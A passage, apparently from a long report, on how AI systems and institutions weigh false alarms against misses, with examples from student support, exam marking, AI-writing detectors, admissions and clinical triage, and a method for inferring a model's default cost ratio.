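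The gap can also make a model look better than it is. On day 28 it was only 0.1 points, but a model that contacted the right number of students but all the wrong ones would have a gap of zero. Student-by-student agreement with the rule is more informative, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for day 56, 89.8% and 51.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because a gap of 43.6 points means at least 43.6% of the recommendations differed from the rule.

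A student "needed action" here if they met conditions that Atkinson chose. The rule prescribes a tutor call mainly for marks below 40 and makes little use of later results, so a student who averaged 70, handed work in on time and later failed would usually count as needing no action. The rule also leaves out the cost ratio. At 5:1, contacting every student would cost about 70 units per 100 students and contacting none about 150, so a college with that ratio would rather call everyone than no one.

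Atkinson estimates that a college with 10,000 students would make about 4,360 unnecessary contacts in each round, each taking 20 to 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,450 to 3,270 hours of staff time, which few colleges could spare. Students may also start to ignore tutors who contact them too often, much as clinicians ignore a tool that warns them too often.

Atkinson then wrote a prompt to correct the over-intervention, stating that most students need no intervention, giving criteria for each action and including at least two examples in which the right answer was to do nothing. Atkinson tried it on a different set-up, in which GPT-4o worked from retrieved summaries of the records, and also reduced the randomness of the model's answers. With its original prompt, this set-up had recommended action for 28.2 points more students than the rule did on day 56. After both changes, it recommended action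 for 5.6 points fewer students than the rule did on that day, and for fewer on the other three dates too.

Atkinson concludes that prompts cannot set this trade-off reliably and that a system has to learn it from labelled cases, but the results are more favourable to prompting than that. Agreement with the rule on day 56 rose from 67.2% to 87.8%, and a second attempt at the prompt might have raised it further. However, the overshoot meant that some students who needed a call under the rule did not get one, which most colleges would consider the worse mistake. The comparison is also rough, because the share of students needing action on day 56 was 29.9% in one test and 23.8% in the other.

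The trained alternative in the paper agreed with the rule on 95.6% of day-56 decisions, but it had learned from the rule's answers. Atkinson's company builds it, a conflict of interest that Atkinson discloses. Atkinson also says that nobody has checked the rule against the judgement of real advisers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no comparable test of a current model seems to have appeared. The study is a good reason to check a new model for over-intervention, but its 73.5% figure can't be used to predict how that model will behave.

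A college should not rely on a second language model for that check. Atkinson used one to rate the quality of the recommendations, and it gave higher ratings to the version of GPT-4o that searched a database than to the one that used retrieved summaries, although the database version agreed with the rule less often. A well-written recommendation to call a student can be persuasive even when the student is doing fine.

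### Marking work

A strict marker takes off marks for anything missing or unclear, while a lenient one gives credit for a sound idea that a student has expressed badly. The strict marker is more likely to withhold marks that students deserve, and the lenient one to award marks that they don't. A teacher might reasonably accept the errors of strict marking in a course on formal proof and those of lenient marking in an introductory course.

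Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared a strict and a lenient prompt on 28 students' scripts from one undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The strict "baseline" prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification. After seeing that it could be too harsh, the researchers added the "liberal" prompt, which allowed partial credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. The table shows how far each model's total for a script was from the human total, on average.

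| Model | Average error, strict prompt (points) | Average error, lenient prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

The lenient prompt reduced the error for every model, but it did not generally make the models better at telling strong scripts from weak ones. The correlation between a model's totals and the human totals roughly measures this ability, where 1 means the totals rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding ten marks to every script would correct a harsh marker's totals without changing the correlation. Similarly, the correlation barely changed for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.48 to 0.46) and ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking (0.46 to 0.45). For Gemini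 3.1 Pro it fell from 0.58 to 0.34, although with 28 scripts some of that drop could be chance. The prompt mostly brought the models' leniency closer to that of the human markers, as changing a threshold does, and left their judgement of the answers about as weak as before.

Even the smallest average error, 8 points, is large, because the human totals spanned only about 30 points. The error figures also ignore direction, so they can't show whether the lenient prompt began to award undeserved marks. The "right" setting here reflects how strictly these particular examiners marked, so a stricter department might have found the baseline prompt suited it better.

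Sapkota and Murshed recommend trying both kinds of prompt on scripts that teachers have already marked, and leaving the final marks to the teachers. Such a trial should count wrongly withheld marks separately from wrongly given ones. A department could then choose between the prompts based on which mistake it considers worse, and send uncertain marks to a teacher.

### Judging whether AI wrote a text

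An AI detector scores a text and flags it if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" might take it for the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Only a calibrated probability can be compared directly with a threshold such as 90.9%.

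In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained several detectors of AI-generated text and simulated their use in a school. They chose thresholds for two of the detectors on one collection of student essays, then applied those thresholds to a second collection, which included work by university students in South Korea who were learning English. The detector that had performed best on the first collection flagged 93% of the human-written essays in the second, at a threshold where it had flagged 1% in the first. The other detector, trained with a focus on performance at low false positive rates, flagged 3% of the human-written essays in the second collection at its own 1% threshold.

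The table shows the second detector's results on the new essays. The last two columns apply its rates to 1,000 essays, assuming that AI wrote 50 of them.

| Target on the original essays | Human-written essays flagged | AI-written essays caught | Honest students flagged per 1,000 essays | AI-written essays caught per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 5% of human-written essays | 15.6% | 94.6% | 148 | 47 |
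| Flag 1% of human-written essays | 3.0% | 89.0% | 28 | 44 |
| Be right about 99% of flagged essays | 0.7% | 84.2% | 6 | 42 |

Going from the loosest of these thresholds to the strictest spares 142 honest students but misses about five more AI-written essays. A school that cares more about false accusations should choose the strictest. Even then, six of the 48 flagged students are honest, so a flagged essay has about an 87% chance of being AI-written. That is below the 90.9% needed to accuse someone at a ratio of 1:10, but it would justify a conversation. Thorat and Caines note that other users might reasonably choose differently. A fake one-star review can damage a seller, so a lower threshold may make sense for a shopping site.

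AI detectors falsely accuse some groups of students more often than others. *Who Wrote This?* recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. According to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), women in UK surveys also worry more than men about false accusations. Newer commercial detectors may do better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran the detector GPTZero on real applications to a US master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. A school can't assume that its own detector does as well, particularly if its students write differently from the people whose essays the vendor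 used to set the threshold.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) also found no false positives when GPTZero and another commercial detector, Pangram, checked 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models existed. With a sample this size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model tested for comparison, flagged 46.7% of the same abstracts. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it could get an equally unreliable answer, though larger models may do better.

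The two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the abstracts after another language model had reworded them to improve the prose. If a school lets students use AI to polish their English, these flags are false positives, and a stricter threshold would remove only some of them. Karr and colleagues found that raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of reworded recent abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

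Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues mathematically that no detector can avoid the trade-off if it examines only a finished text. The marker usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, and some students' natural writing overlaps with what AI produces. Any detector that catches a useful share of AI writing must therefore falsely flag some honest students. Their number need not be large, and the results for old abstracts suggest that it can be small. Even so, a student who submits 40 essays over a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one in three chance of at least one if the errors are independent. If they aren't, which may well be the case, the same few students would be flagged repeatedly. Garland, like Karr and colleagues, concludes that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct.

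### Admissions

When a course has a fixed number of places, admitting a weaker applicant means rejecting a stronger one. The number of places largely determines the admission threshold, so a college mainly needs a good ranking of applicants. A model that reads one application at a time and answers "admit" or "reject" may admit several times more applicants than the course can hold, or none. Its false negatives are also hard to count, since a college rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

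In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to decide whether to admit 30,000 invented applicants to 60 US colleges. The profiles contained grades, test scores, activities and signs of family income, but no essays. Mistral 7B admitted over 40% of applicants even to colleges that accept fewer than 15%, while Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone. Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% of applicants to moderately selective colleges when the prompt gave the acceptance rate only as a range, 30% to 50%, but 33.3% when the prompt gave the exact rate. Giving the exact rate barely changed Mistral's decisions. Llama's admission rates became plausible only when the researchers asked it to explain its decisions.

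The models also favoured poorer applicants over richer ones with similar academic records. When the prompt gave only the range, applicants who qualified for a fee waiver had 1.9 to 5.9 times the odds of admission of those who did not. Nghiem and colleagues observe that real admissions often favour richer applicants, so some colleges might welcome this as a correction. But nobody at the college would have chosen the policy, and the size of the advantage depended on the model and the prompt. These are old models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A college considering a newer model could run the same kind of test on its own past applications.

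Hidden settings remain a problem when people make the decision. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied prohibited AI-written essays but did not enforce the rule with a detector. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for hundreds of other details in the application. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, for a total difference of about 3.5 percentage points.

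When Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge which essays were AI-written, the staff's AUROC was only 0.70. Of the essays that staff suspected, GPTZero classed about a third as human-written. Staff also gave suspected essays lower ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and for whether AI had written them. An applicant who wrote every word could therefore lose out for sounding like a chatbot, without learning of the suspicion or having a chance to answer it. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

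## Choosing how to weigh one error against the other

Few people can say offhand how many times worse a missed stroke is than an unnecessary trip to hospital. It is usually easier to say how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. If a hospital would accept up to N, it is treating a missed emergency as N times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and its action threshold is a probability of 1/(1 + N). A college can likewise ask how many unneeded calls it would accept to avoid missing one failing student.

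### From accepted numbers to a threshold

Suppose the staff of an emergency department would accept four unnecessary referrals to catch one emergency, but not five. N is then 4, and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. Among every five patients with a 20% chance of an emergency, about one has an emergency and four do not, so referring all five produces the ratio that the staff would accept. A department that would accept 19 unnecessary referrals has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%, so a patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should be referred to this department but not to the first. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

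N counts only the unnecessary referrals, not the patient who needed one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Nine of those biopsies are unnecessary, so N is 9 and the threshold, 1/(N + 1), is 10%. Using 10 as N would give 9.1%, which hardly matters. But if the doctor would do no more than two biopsies to find one cancer, the threshold is 50%, and the same mistake would lower it to 33%.

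N also describes the patients closest to the threshold, not the average patient. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a November 2026 study of about 260 men, compared a prediction model with a standard rule for choosing whom to biopsy. With a 25% threshold, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no more significant cancers than the rule did. With a 30% threshold, it avoided 65 and missed six more cancers. Moving from 25% to 30% therefore avoids 21 more biopsies, 15 of them unnecessary, and misses six more cancers. That is 2.5 unnecessary biopsies avoided for each missed cancer, so the move is worthwhile only for someone who considers a missed cancer less than 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Comparing the 30% threshold directly with the rule makes the higher threshold look better, with 59 unnecessary biopsies avoided, or almost ten for each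 missed cancer, but 44 of those could be avoided at 25% without missing more cancers.

Measured benefits and harms can supply part of the ratio, as in Habbema's example of the blood clot, where both were counted in deaths. If a drug prevents heart attacks but sometimes causes strokes, someone still has to judge how bad a stroke is compared with a heart attack.

Staff can also choose a threshold by looking at its consequences. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the team that will use a prediction model sees how many alerts it would get at each of several thresholds, and how many would be correct. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with 930 cases over ten months, 205 of which have the outcome the model is meant to predict.

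| Threshold | Alerts per month | Correct alerts in ten months | False alerts in ten months | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 7 | 39 | 33 | 166 |
| 19.2% | 49 | 154 | 340 | 51 |
| 18.2% | 52 | 162 | 358 | 43 |

Lowering the threshold from 58.6% to 19.2% catches 115 more cases and adds 307 false alerts, or about 2.7 for each extra case. A team willing to accept four false alerts per extra case should lower the threshold. But if each alert recommends a consultation with a palliative care specialist, the hospital may not have enough specialists for 49 consultations a month. Yan and colleagues suggest that the child's own team could check each alert first and call a specialist only for some, which would save the specialists' time but give the child's team more work.

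### When staff or beds run short

A shortage adds to the harm done by every referral, including the correct ones. Suppose a missed emergency does 19 units of harm and an unnecessary referral does 1, so the threshold for referral is a 5% chance of an emergency. When the department fills up, each new arrival also delays other patients, which adds 3 units of harm. An unnecessary referral now does 4 units of harm. A correct referral does 3, so missing an emergency is only 16 units worse than catching it. The ratio falls to 4:1, and the threshold rises to 20%. A patient with a 10% chance of an emergency, whom the department would have wanted to see before it filled up, should now stay at home, even though a missed emergency still does 19 units of harm.

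Sometimes the limit is absolute. If an intensive care unit has three free beds, a fourth patient can't have one, whatever the threshold. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much of a model's benefit such a limit removes, and find that the limit changes the best way to allocate the beds. In one case, the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive then carries a larger penalty, so the converted beds need a higher threshold than the ordinary ones. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review from February 2026, recommends working out in advance how the best threshold changes with the number of beds and staff.

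A department should write down both thresholds, the 5% it would use with enough staff and the 20% it uses when full. If it records only the 20%, people may come to see that figure as medically correct, and managers will not see how many emergencies the department misses because it is short of staff. But a chatbot that advises people at home usually has no information about how busy the nearest hospital is.

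### Whose answer should count

Patients and professionals can give very different values of N. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals chose between a standard scan for bowel cancer and an enhanced one. The enhanced scan found an extra 10% of cancers but also wrongly flagged more healthy people. The typical patient would accept it if it flagged up to an extra 85% of healthy people, and the typical professional up to an extra 25%. If 0.2% of the people scanned have cancer, as the researchers assumed, these limits amount to about 4,250 and 1,250 false positives for each extra cancer found.

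Percentages make such trade-offs hard to judge. If a quarter of the people scanned had cancer, the professionals' limit would mean 7.5 false positives for each extra cancer found, not 1,250. Asking about numbers of people avoids this problem. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked two samples of the UK public to compare the numbers of cancers and deaths that screening would prevent with the numbers of false positives, false negatives and overdiagnoses (detected cancers that would never have caused harm).

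Even so, a hospital should not expect surveys to give it a single number. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* would accept 205 more false positives to save one life. The paper cites a study of breast screening in which women would accept about 48, and another in which 63% of respondents considered 500 or more reasonable. The cancers and the questions differed, and saving a life is not the same as finding a case, so a triage system cannot use any of these figures directly as its N.

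Professionals have seen both kinds of mistake, but they may fear blame for a miss more than for an unnecessary test. The institution has a stake because it may be held responsible for what its system does. A Canadian tribunal, for example, made Air Canada honour a refund that its chatbot had wrongly promised (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, 2024). But an institution that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits might choose a higher ratio than its patients would.

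A reasonable rule is to give the most weight to the views of the people who bear the consequences of both errors. A man deciding whether to have a biopsy bears nearly all the consequences, so his attitude should largely settle the matter. In a crowded emergency department, one patient's unnecessary visit lengthens another's wait, so no single patient can fairly decide how to weigh the errors. The department has to decide for all of them, preferably after asking some of them. When a teacher suspects that AI wrote an essay, either error mainly harms students, which is a good reason for the school to set the threshold and to consult students about it.

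### How much professionals differ

Staff can make different decisions about the same cases, so an institution can't settle how to weigh the two errors just by copying what its staff already do. In *A Machine Learning Methodology for Identification and Triage of Heart Failure Exacerbations*, one doctor judged that 87.5% of a set of cases needed medical attention, and another judged that 34.0% did. A model trained on the first doctor's answers would learn a much lower threshold for recommending medical attention than one trained on the second's. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring levels of urgency, but even a small disagreement changes what happens to the patient when one level means "see a doctor" and the next means "stay at home".

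It is less clear that attitudes to risk cause these differences. In Pearson and colleagues' study of chest pain, risk-avoiding physicians admitted far more patients than risk seekers did, but they all worked at one hospital. *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* (Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues, 2024) covered 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts and 392,676 visits between 2015 and 2017. Clinicians at the 25th percentile admitted 36.3% of their patients, and those at the 75th percentile admitted 48%. Differences between their patients did not explain all the variation.

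The clinicians had also answered questionnaires about their willingness to take risks, their stress from uncertainty, their fear of malpractice claims and their need for definite answers. Only willingness to take risks was significantly related to admissions, and its correlation of −0.09 explained less than 1% of the variation. The clinicians answered the questions at least two years after the visits, which may have weakened the link. They also had no consistent tendency to admit across different complaints. Those who admitted unusually many patients with heart complaints often did the same for patients who had fainted, but admitting many patients with urinary problems was almost unrelated to admitting many who had fainted.

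Other studies give mixed evidence on whether clinicians' attitudes to risk and uncertainty affect their decisions. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review, reports nearly identical admission rates for paediatric emergency physicians who were more and less averse to risk (31.1% and 30.1%). It also includes a study in which general practitioners who were uncomfortable with uncertainty were more likely to order a blood test for prostate cancer. *Why clinicians overtest* cites a study of 1,029 emergency physicians, more than half of whom tested patients whose risk was well below the explicit threshold, because uncertainty made them uncomfortable. It also cites a survey that found no significant link between risk aversion and ordering heart tests, though the survey may have been too small to detect one.

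Clinicians clearly differ in whom they admit and test, but a general questionnaire poorly predicts what each of them will do. A hospital that wants to know its staff's cost ratio should ask about each decision separately. Part of the disagreement may also be about which harms matter. *Variability of the impact of adverse events on physicians' decision making* found that physicians differed substantially in the importance they gave to particular side effects, so two doctors with the same N for one drug might have different values of N for another.

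These studies cover clinicians, and their figures may not hold for teachers. With little effort, a college could test its own tutors by giving several of them the mid-term records of the same 40 past students and asking each tutor, separately, which students they would have called. If one tutor would have called 25 students and another eight, the college has no shared practice for a model to copy, and the tutors have a specific disagreement to discuss.

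### One patient or ten thousand

People who agree on the ratio may still disagree about whether a model should follow it strictly or be more cautious in individual cases. This disagreement is part of what the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car or a robot nurse can't be morally responsible for what it does, so Thoma treats it as a "moral proxy" acting on behalf of a person. The problem is to decide whether that person is a low-level agent, such as a driver or a nurse, who would otherwise have made the individual decision, or a high-level agent, such as a developer or a regulator, who controls thousands of these decisions at once.

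Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people would choose the first, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. They can value every life equally and still choose the first option to avoid the risk of saving no one.

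Now suppose a designer must choose one policy for a hundred such rescues. Always choosing the certain option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%, so refusing the gamble seems unreasonable. The cautious rescuer and the gambling designer can both be right, because one faces a single rescue and the other faces a hundred. But the software can follow only one policy, so someone has to decide whether it should choose as the rescuer would or as the designer would.

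Thoma thinks either answer has a serious drawback. If the software stands in for individuals and copies their caution, more people will almost certainly die. If it stands in for the designer, individual users will have to bear risks they would have refused, and companies or governments will control decisions that many people used to make for themselves. Both answers also make it harder to divide the blame. A nurse could fairly object to being held responsible for a choice that makes sense only as a policy for thousands of patients, and a developer could object to being held responsible for the extra deaths caused by copying cautious users.

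The same conflict can arise in triage. Suppose a hospital uses a ratio of 19:1, counting one missed emergency as equal to 19 unnecessary visits, so it refers patients only when their chance of an emergency is above 5%. A nurse with one patient at 3% might want to refer them anyway, to be safe. Across 10,000 such patients, referring everyone would cause 9,700 unnecessary visits, while referring no one would miss 300 emergencies, equivalent to 5,700 unnecessary visits. By the hospital's own ratio, the nurse's caution would make the total much worse.

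However, the 5,700 units represent 300 missed emergencies, and a nurse who finds that number intolerable may disagree with the ratio. At 40:1, the threshold would be 2.4% and referring everyone would be right, whether for one patient or for 10,000. Thoma's argument applies only to caution beyond what the ratio already includes, so it doesn't rule out a high ratio. A hospital should therefore choose a ratio that reflects the full weight it gives to missed emergencies, then apply the resulting threshold consistently, without adding a further safety margin in each case.

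The argument for gambling also depends on there being many independent cases. If the chance of saving three people were 34%, then over a hundred rescues gambling would save 102 people on average, still slightly more than the certain option, but it would save fewer nearly half the time. Thoma assumes that one rescue's outcome does not affect another's, which may not be true of a language model's mistakes. If a model misreads an unusual sign of a stroke, it may do so in every hospital that uses it. The errors then add up instead of averaging out, which gives even a regulator some reason to be cautious.

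Thoma's account of how people choose rests on intuition rather than a survey, but it fits what is known about choices involving money. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but would be more willing to accept a hundred such tosses. The evidence on medical choices is weaker, since most experiments comparing decisions about one patient with decisions about many found no reliable difference.

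### Copying the user or fixing the tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote their report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with a grant from OpenAI. It covers AI agents that act for people with little supervision, and offers two models of how an agent's attitude to risk should relate to its user's. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude, as a good personal assistant would when booking a table or a flight. An "off-the-shelf tool" is a means of getting good results. Its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk, and users judge it by its record.

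The proxy model makes most sense if people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Suppose a cautious saver discovers that an adviser secretly gambled the savings and won. Despite the profit, the adviser has harmed the saver if the saver cares about not being exposed to such risks, but not if the saver cares only about the money. Patients can likewise feel harmed by a doctor who took a chance with their health, even if it turned out well.

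However, Clatterbuck and colleagues don't count doctors as their patients' representatives. A doctor doesn't have to order every test for an anxious patient or perform a reckless operation for a bold one. This suggests that a system giving medical advice should act more like a tool than a proxy, but allow for the patient's wishes where the patient bears most of the consequences. Triage and accusations of cheating affect other people too much for a model to adopt its user's attitude to risk.

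Copying people's attitudes to risk is also difficult in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor basis for it, because the results change with the stakes and the context and don't predict real behaviour well. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They consider people's descriptions of their own general attitude more reliable, though less detailed. But in the study by Smulowitz and colleagues, such descriptions barely predicted whom a clinician would admit, so a stable answer to a general question may still be a poor guide to a particular decision. If a model is to follow a patient's attitude, it would do better to ask about the decision directly, for example, "Would you want to go to hospital if there were a one in twenty chance that this was serious?"

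### Who should be able to change the setting

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe five arrangements between fully copying the user's attitude to risk and using a single fixed attitude, such as a default that moves partway towards the user's attitude, or a menu of fixed versions. One sets the attitude by the user's demographic group, which would be hard to defend in a clinic or a school. A cautious young man could get bold advice just because other young men take more risks. For most institutions, the practical options are a fixed cautious setting, free adjustment, adjustment within limits, and a model that gives only probabilities.

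A fixed, cautious setting treats everyone alike and gives a hospital only one version to test. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's argument for it, which is that someone deciding for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them without belts, but needn't ask before getting the belts repaired and arriving late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the argument includes the harm of a loss but leaves out the harm of missing out on something good. In a hospital, the cautious choice can also directly harm other patients, whereas the driver's delay doesn't directly harm other people.

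"Safety first" is also an unclear rule, because the right choice between two errors depends on how common the condition is. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two tests for tuberculosis. Kit A wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of infected ones, while Kit B wrongly flags 10% and misses 1%. They advise choosing Kit B if a missed infection is worse than unnecessary treatment, but that is reason enough only if at least half of the people tested are infected. If 1% are infected, Kit B finds 0.9 more infections and gives 89 more false alarms per 1,000 people, so it is better only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that fixes a cautious setting without checking how common the condition is could end up weighing misses against false alarms at a ratio that none of its staff would defend.

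One argument for letting users adjust the setting freely is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and a company has no business settling the matter for them. Thoma takes this argument seriously. Vickers and colleagues describe how a man with young children might want a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might wait until the risk was higher, and neither would be making a mistake. The argument is much weaker when the user doesn't bear the consequences. A teacher who makes an AI detector more sensitive is taking a risk with the students' records, and a patient who chooses the most cautious setting may take a place in the queue from someone sicker. Users may also not understand what they are choosing, particularly if the setting is a slider marked from "cautious" to "bold".

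Limits can exclude settings that nobody could justify. Vickers and colleagues, using prostate biopsy as an example, consider it unreasonable to demand a cancer risk above 20% before accepting a biopsy, and think a threshold below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for such a painful procedure. A clinic could let patients choose a threshold of 5%, 10% or 20%. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest presenting such choices the way pension providers do. One investment firm's table shows that a conservative mix of investments would have grown by 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive mix by 10.0%, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A clinic could show how many missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies each threshold would lead to among 1,000 similar patients.

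The drawback is that someone must still choose the limits and the default for patients who express no preference. The clinic also has to test three settings instead of one and record who changed them. This extra work is probably worthwhile for decisions that mainly affect the patient. For triage, the department should choose the setting and adjust it as conditions change, but individual patients and nurses should not be able to adjust it. The same applies to a school's threshold for accusing students, but a tutor with free time could reasonably lower the threshold for offering help.

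A model can state only probabilities, such as an 8% chance that a patient has an emergency, and leave the people responsible for the decision to apply their own values. They can then revise those values without changing the model. This can work well in a hospital where the staff have agreed on a threshold and checked that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Without an agreed threshold, each clinician applies their own, and the patient's treatment depends on who is on duty. Vickers and colleagues observe that nobody can use a model's risk estimate of 40% to make a decision without knowing whether that is high or low. A patient at home who is told they have an 8% chance of an emergency has the same problem, and probably asked the model because they didn't know whether to go to hospital.

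## Measuring the trade-off a model makes by default

A hospital that has settled on a cost ratio of 10:1 needs to know which ratio a model already follows. A model that behaves as though the ratio were 8:1 may need no correction, while one at 1:1 would tell many patients with emergencies to stay home. Researchers can infer the ratio by comparing a model's decisions with the probabilities it gives for the same cases, but they can't infer it from accuracy scores. Economists call this approach revealed preference because it infers what people value from what they choose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to medical diagnosis, and the triage study that Yamin and colleagues published in July uses the same method.

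### From decisions to a cost ratio

The procedure starts with a set of written cases like those the model will face. It compares two answers from the same model, so nobody needs to know how the cases turned out. Yamin and colleagues could therefore estimate default ratios from all 1,248 cases in the triage study, including hundreds in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. The cases must cover a range of probabilities, with many near the likely threshold. If a model refers a patient it thinks has a 90% chance of needing an emergency department and keeps home one it thinks has a 1% chance, its ratio could be anything from 1:9 to 99:1.

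Next, the model states a probability for each case. One triage case described a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now felt fine. The researchers asked for the probability that he needed emergency-level care, as a single number between 0 and 1. They didn't mention costs, thresholds or what would happen next, because a model might change its estimate if it expected the estimate to affect a decision.

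The model makes the decision in a separate conversation, where it gets the same description and answers yes or no to whether the man should go to the emergency department now. The conversations are separate because a model that can see a probability decides differently. In the diagnosis study, adding a model's own earlier estimate to the decision prompt made the models more willing to commit to a diagnosis and substantially changed the cost ratios inferred from their choices. The decision prompt should therefore match the one in the working system, and include a probability only if that system will show the model one before it decides.

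The last step is to find the cost ratio that best explains the decisions. Suppose a model gives these answers for six patients.

| Stated probability of an emergency | Decision |
|---|---|
| 3% | Stay at home |
| 10% | Stay at home |
| 20% | Stay at home |
| 30% | Refer |
| 45% | Refer |
| 80% | Refer |

The model's threshold is between 20% and 30%. A threshold of p* implies a ratio of (1 − p*) / p*, so the default trade-off is between about 2.3:1 (0.7/0.3, at 30%) and 4:1 (0.8/0.2, at 20%). Testing more cases between 20% and 30% would narrow the range. For example, if the model also refers a patient it puts at 25%, the ratio is at least 3:1. Measuring a very cautious model's trade-off requires many cases at the low end, since a model that refers at 2% but not at 1% could have any ratio from 49:1 to 99:1.

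The wording of the probability question can distort the result. Whether someone "needs" emergency care is partly a value judgement, since many doctors would say that a patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack needs to be seen. If a model takes "needs" to mean "should go", it will tend to refer the patient whenever the probability it gives is above 50%, and the procedure will give a ratio near 1:1 however cautious the model is. It is safer to ask about an event that someone could check later, such as a heart attack.

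A college can use the same procedure by asking the model for the probability that a student will fail and, separately, whether a tutor should call the student. The ratio will also reflect how much the model predicts a call would help.

### Fitting a ratio to inconsistent choices

Real decisions are rarely as tidy as those in the table, and often no single threshold fits them all. Both studies by Yamin and colleagues therefore use a logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices that are partly unpredictable. It assumes that a decision-maker usually picks the option with the lower expected cost, and that exceptions are most common when the two options cost nearly the same. For a referral, the formula is:

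log-odds of referring = [p × cFN − (1 − p) × cFP] / β

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of referring divided by the chance of not referring. The term in brackets is the expected cost of keeping the patient at home minus the expected cost of referring them, and β describes how erratic the choices are. At the threshold, the term in brackets is zero and the model refers half the time. If a false negative has a cost of 12, a false positive has a cost of 4 and β is 1, the cost ratio is 3:1 and the threshold is 25%. The chance of a referral is then 17% for a patient whose risk is 15%, 50% at a risk of 25%, 83% at 35% and 98% at 50%.

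Fitting the formula means finding the costs that make the model's actual choices most likely across all the cases. For example, a referral at 35% has an 83% chance under the costs above but only a 23% chance if both errors cost 4, so it is evidence for a ratio of 3:1 over 1:1. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the cases shows how much the ratio depends on which cases the researchers chose.

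The choices reveal only the ratio of the costs. Multiplying cFN, cFP and β by ten leaves every probability of referral unchanged, so an observer can't tell whether a model weights both errors ten times as heavily or chooses with a tenth of the randomness. Researchers usually set β to 1 and report the ratio, which is enough to determine the threshold.

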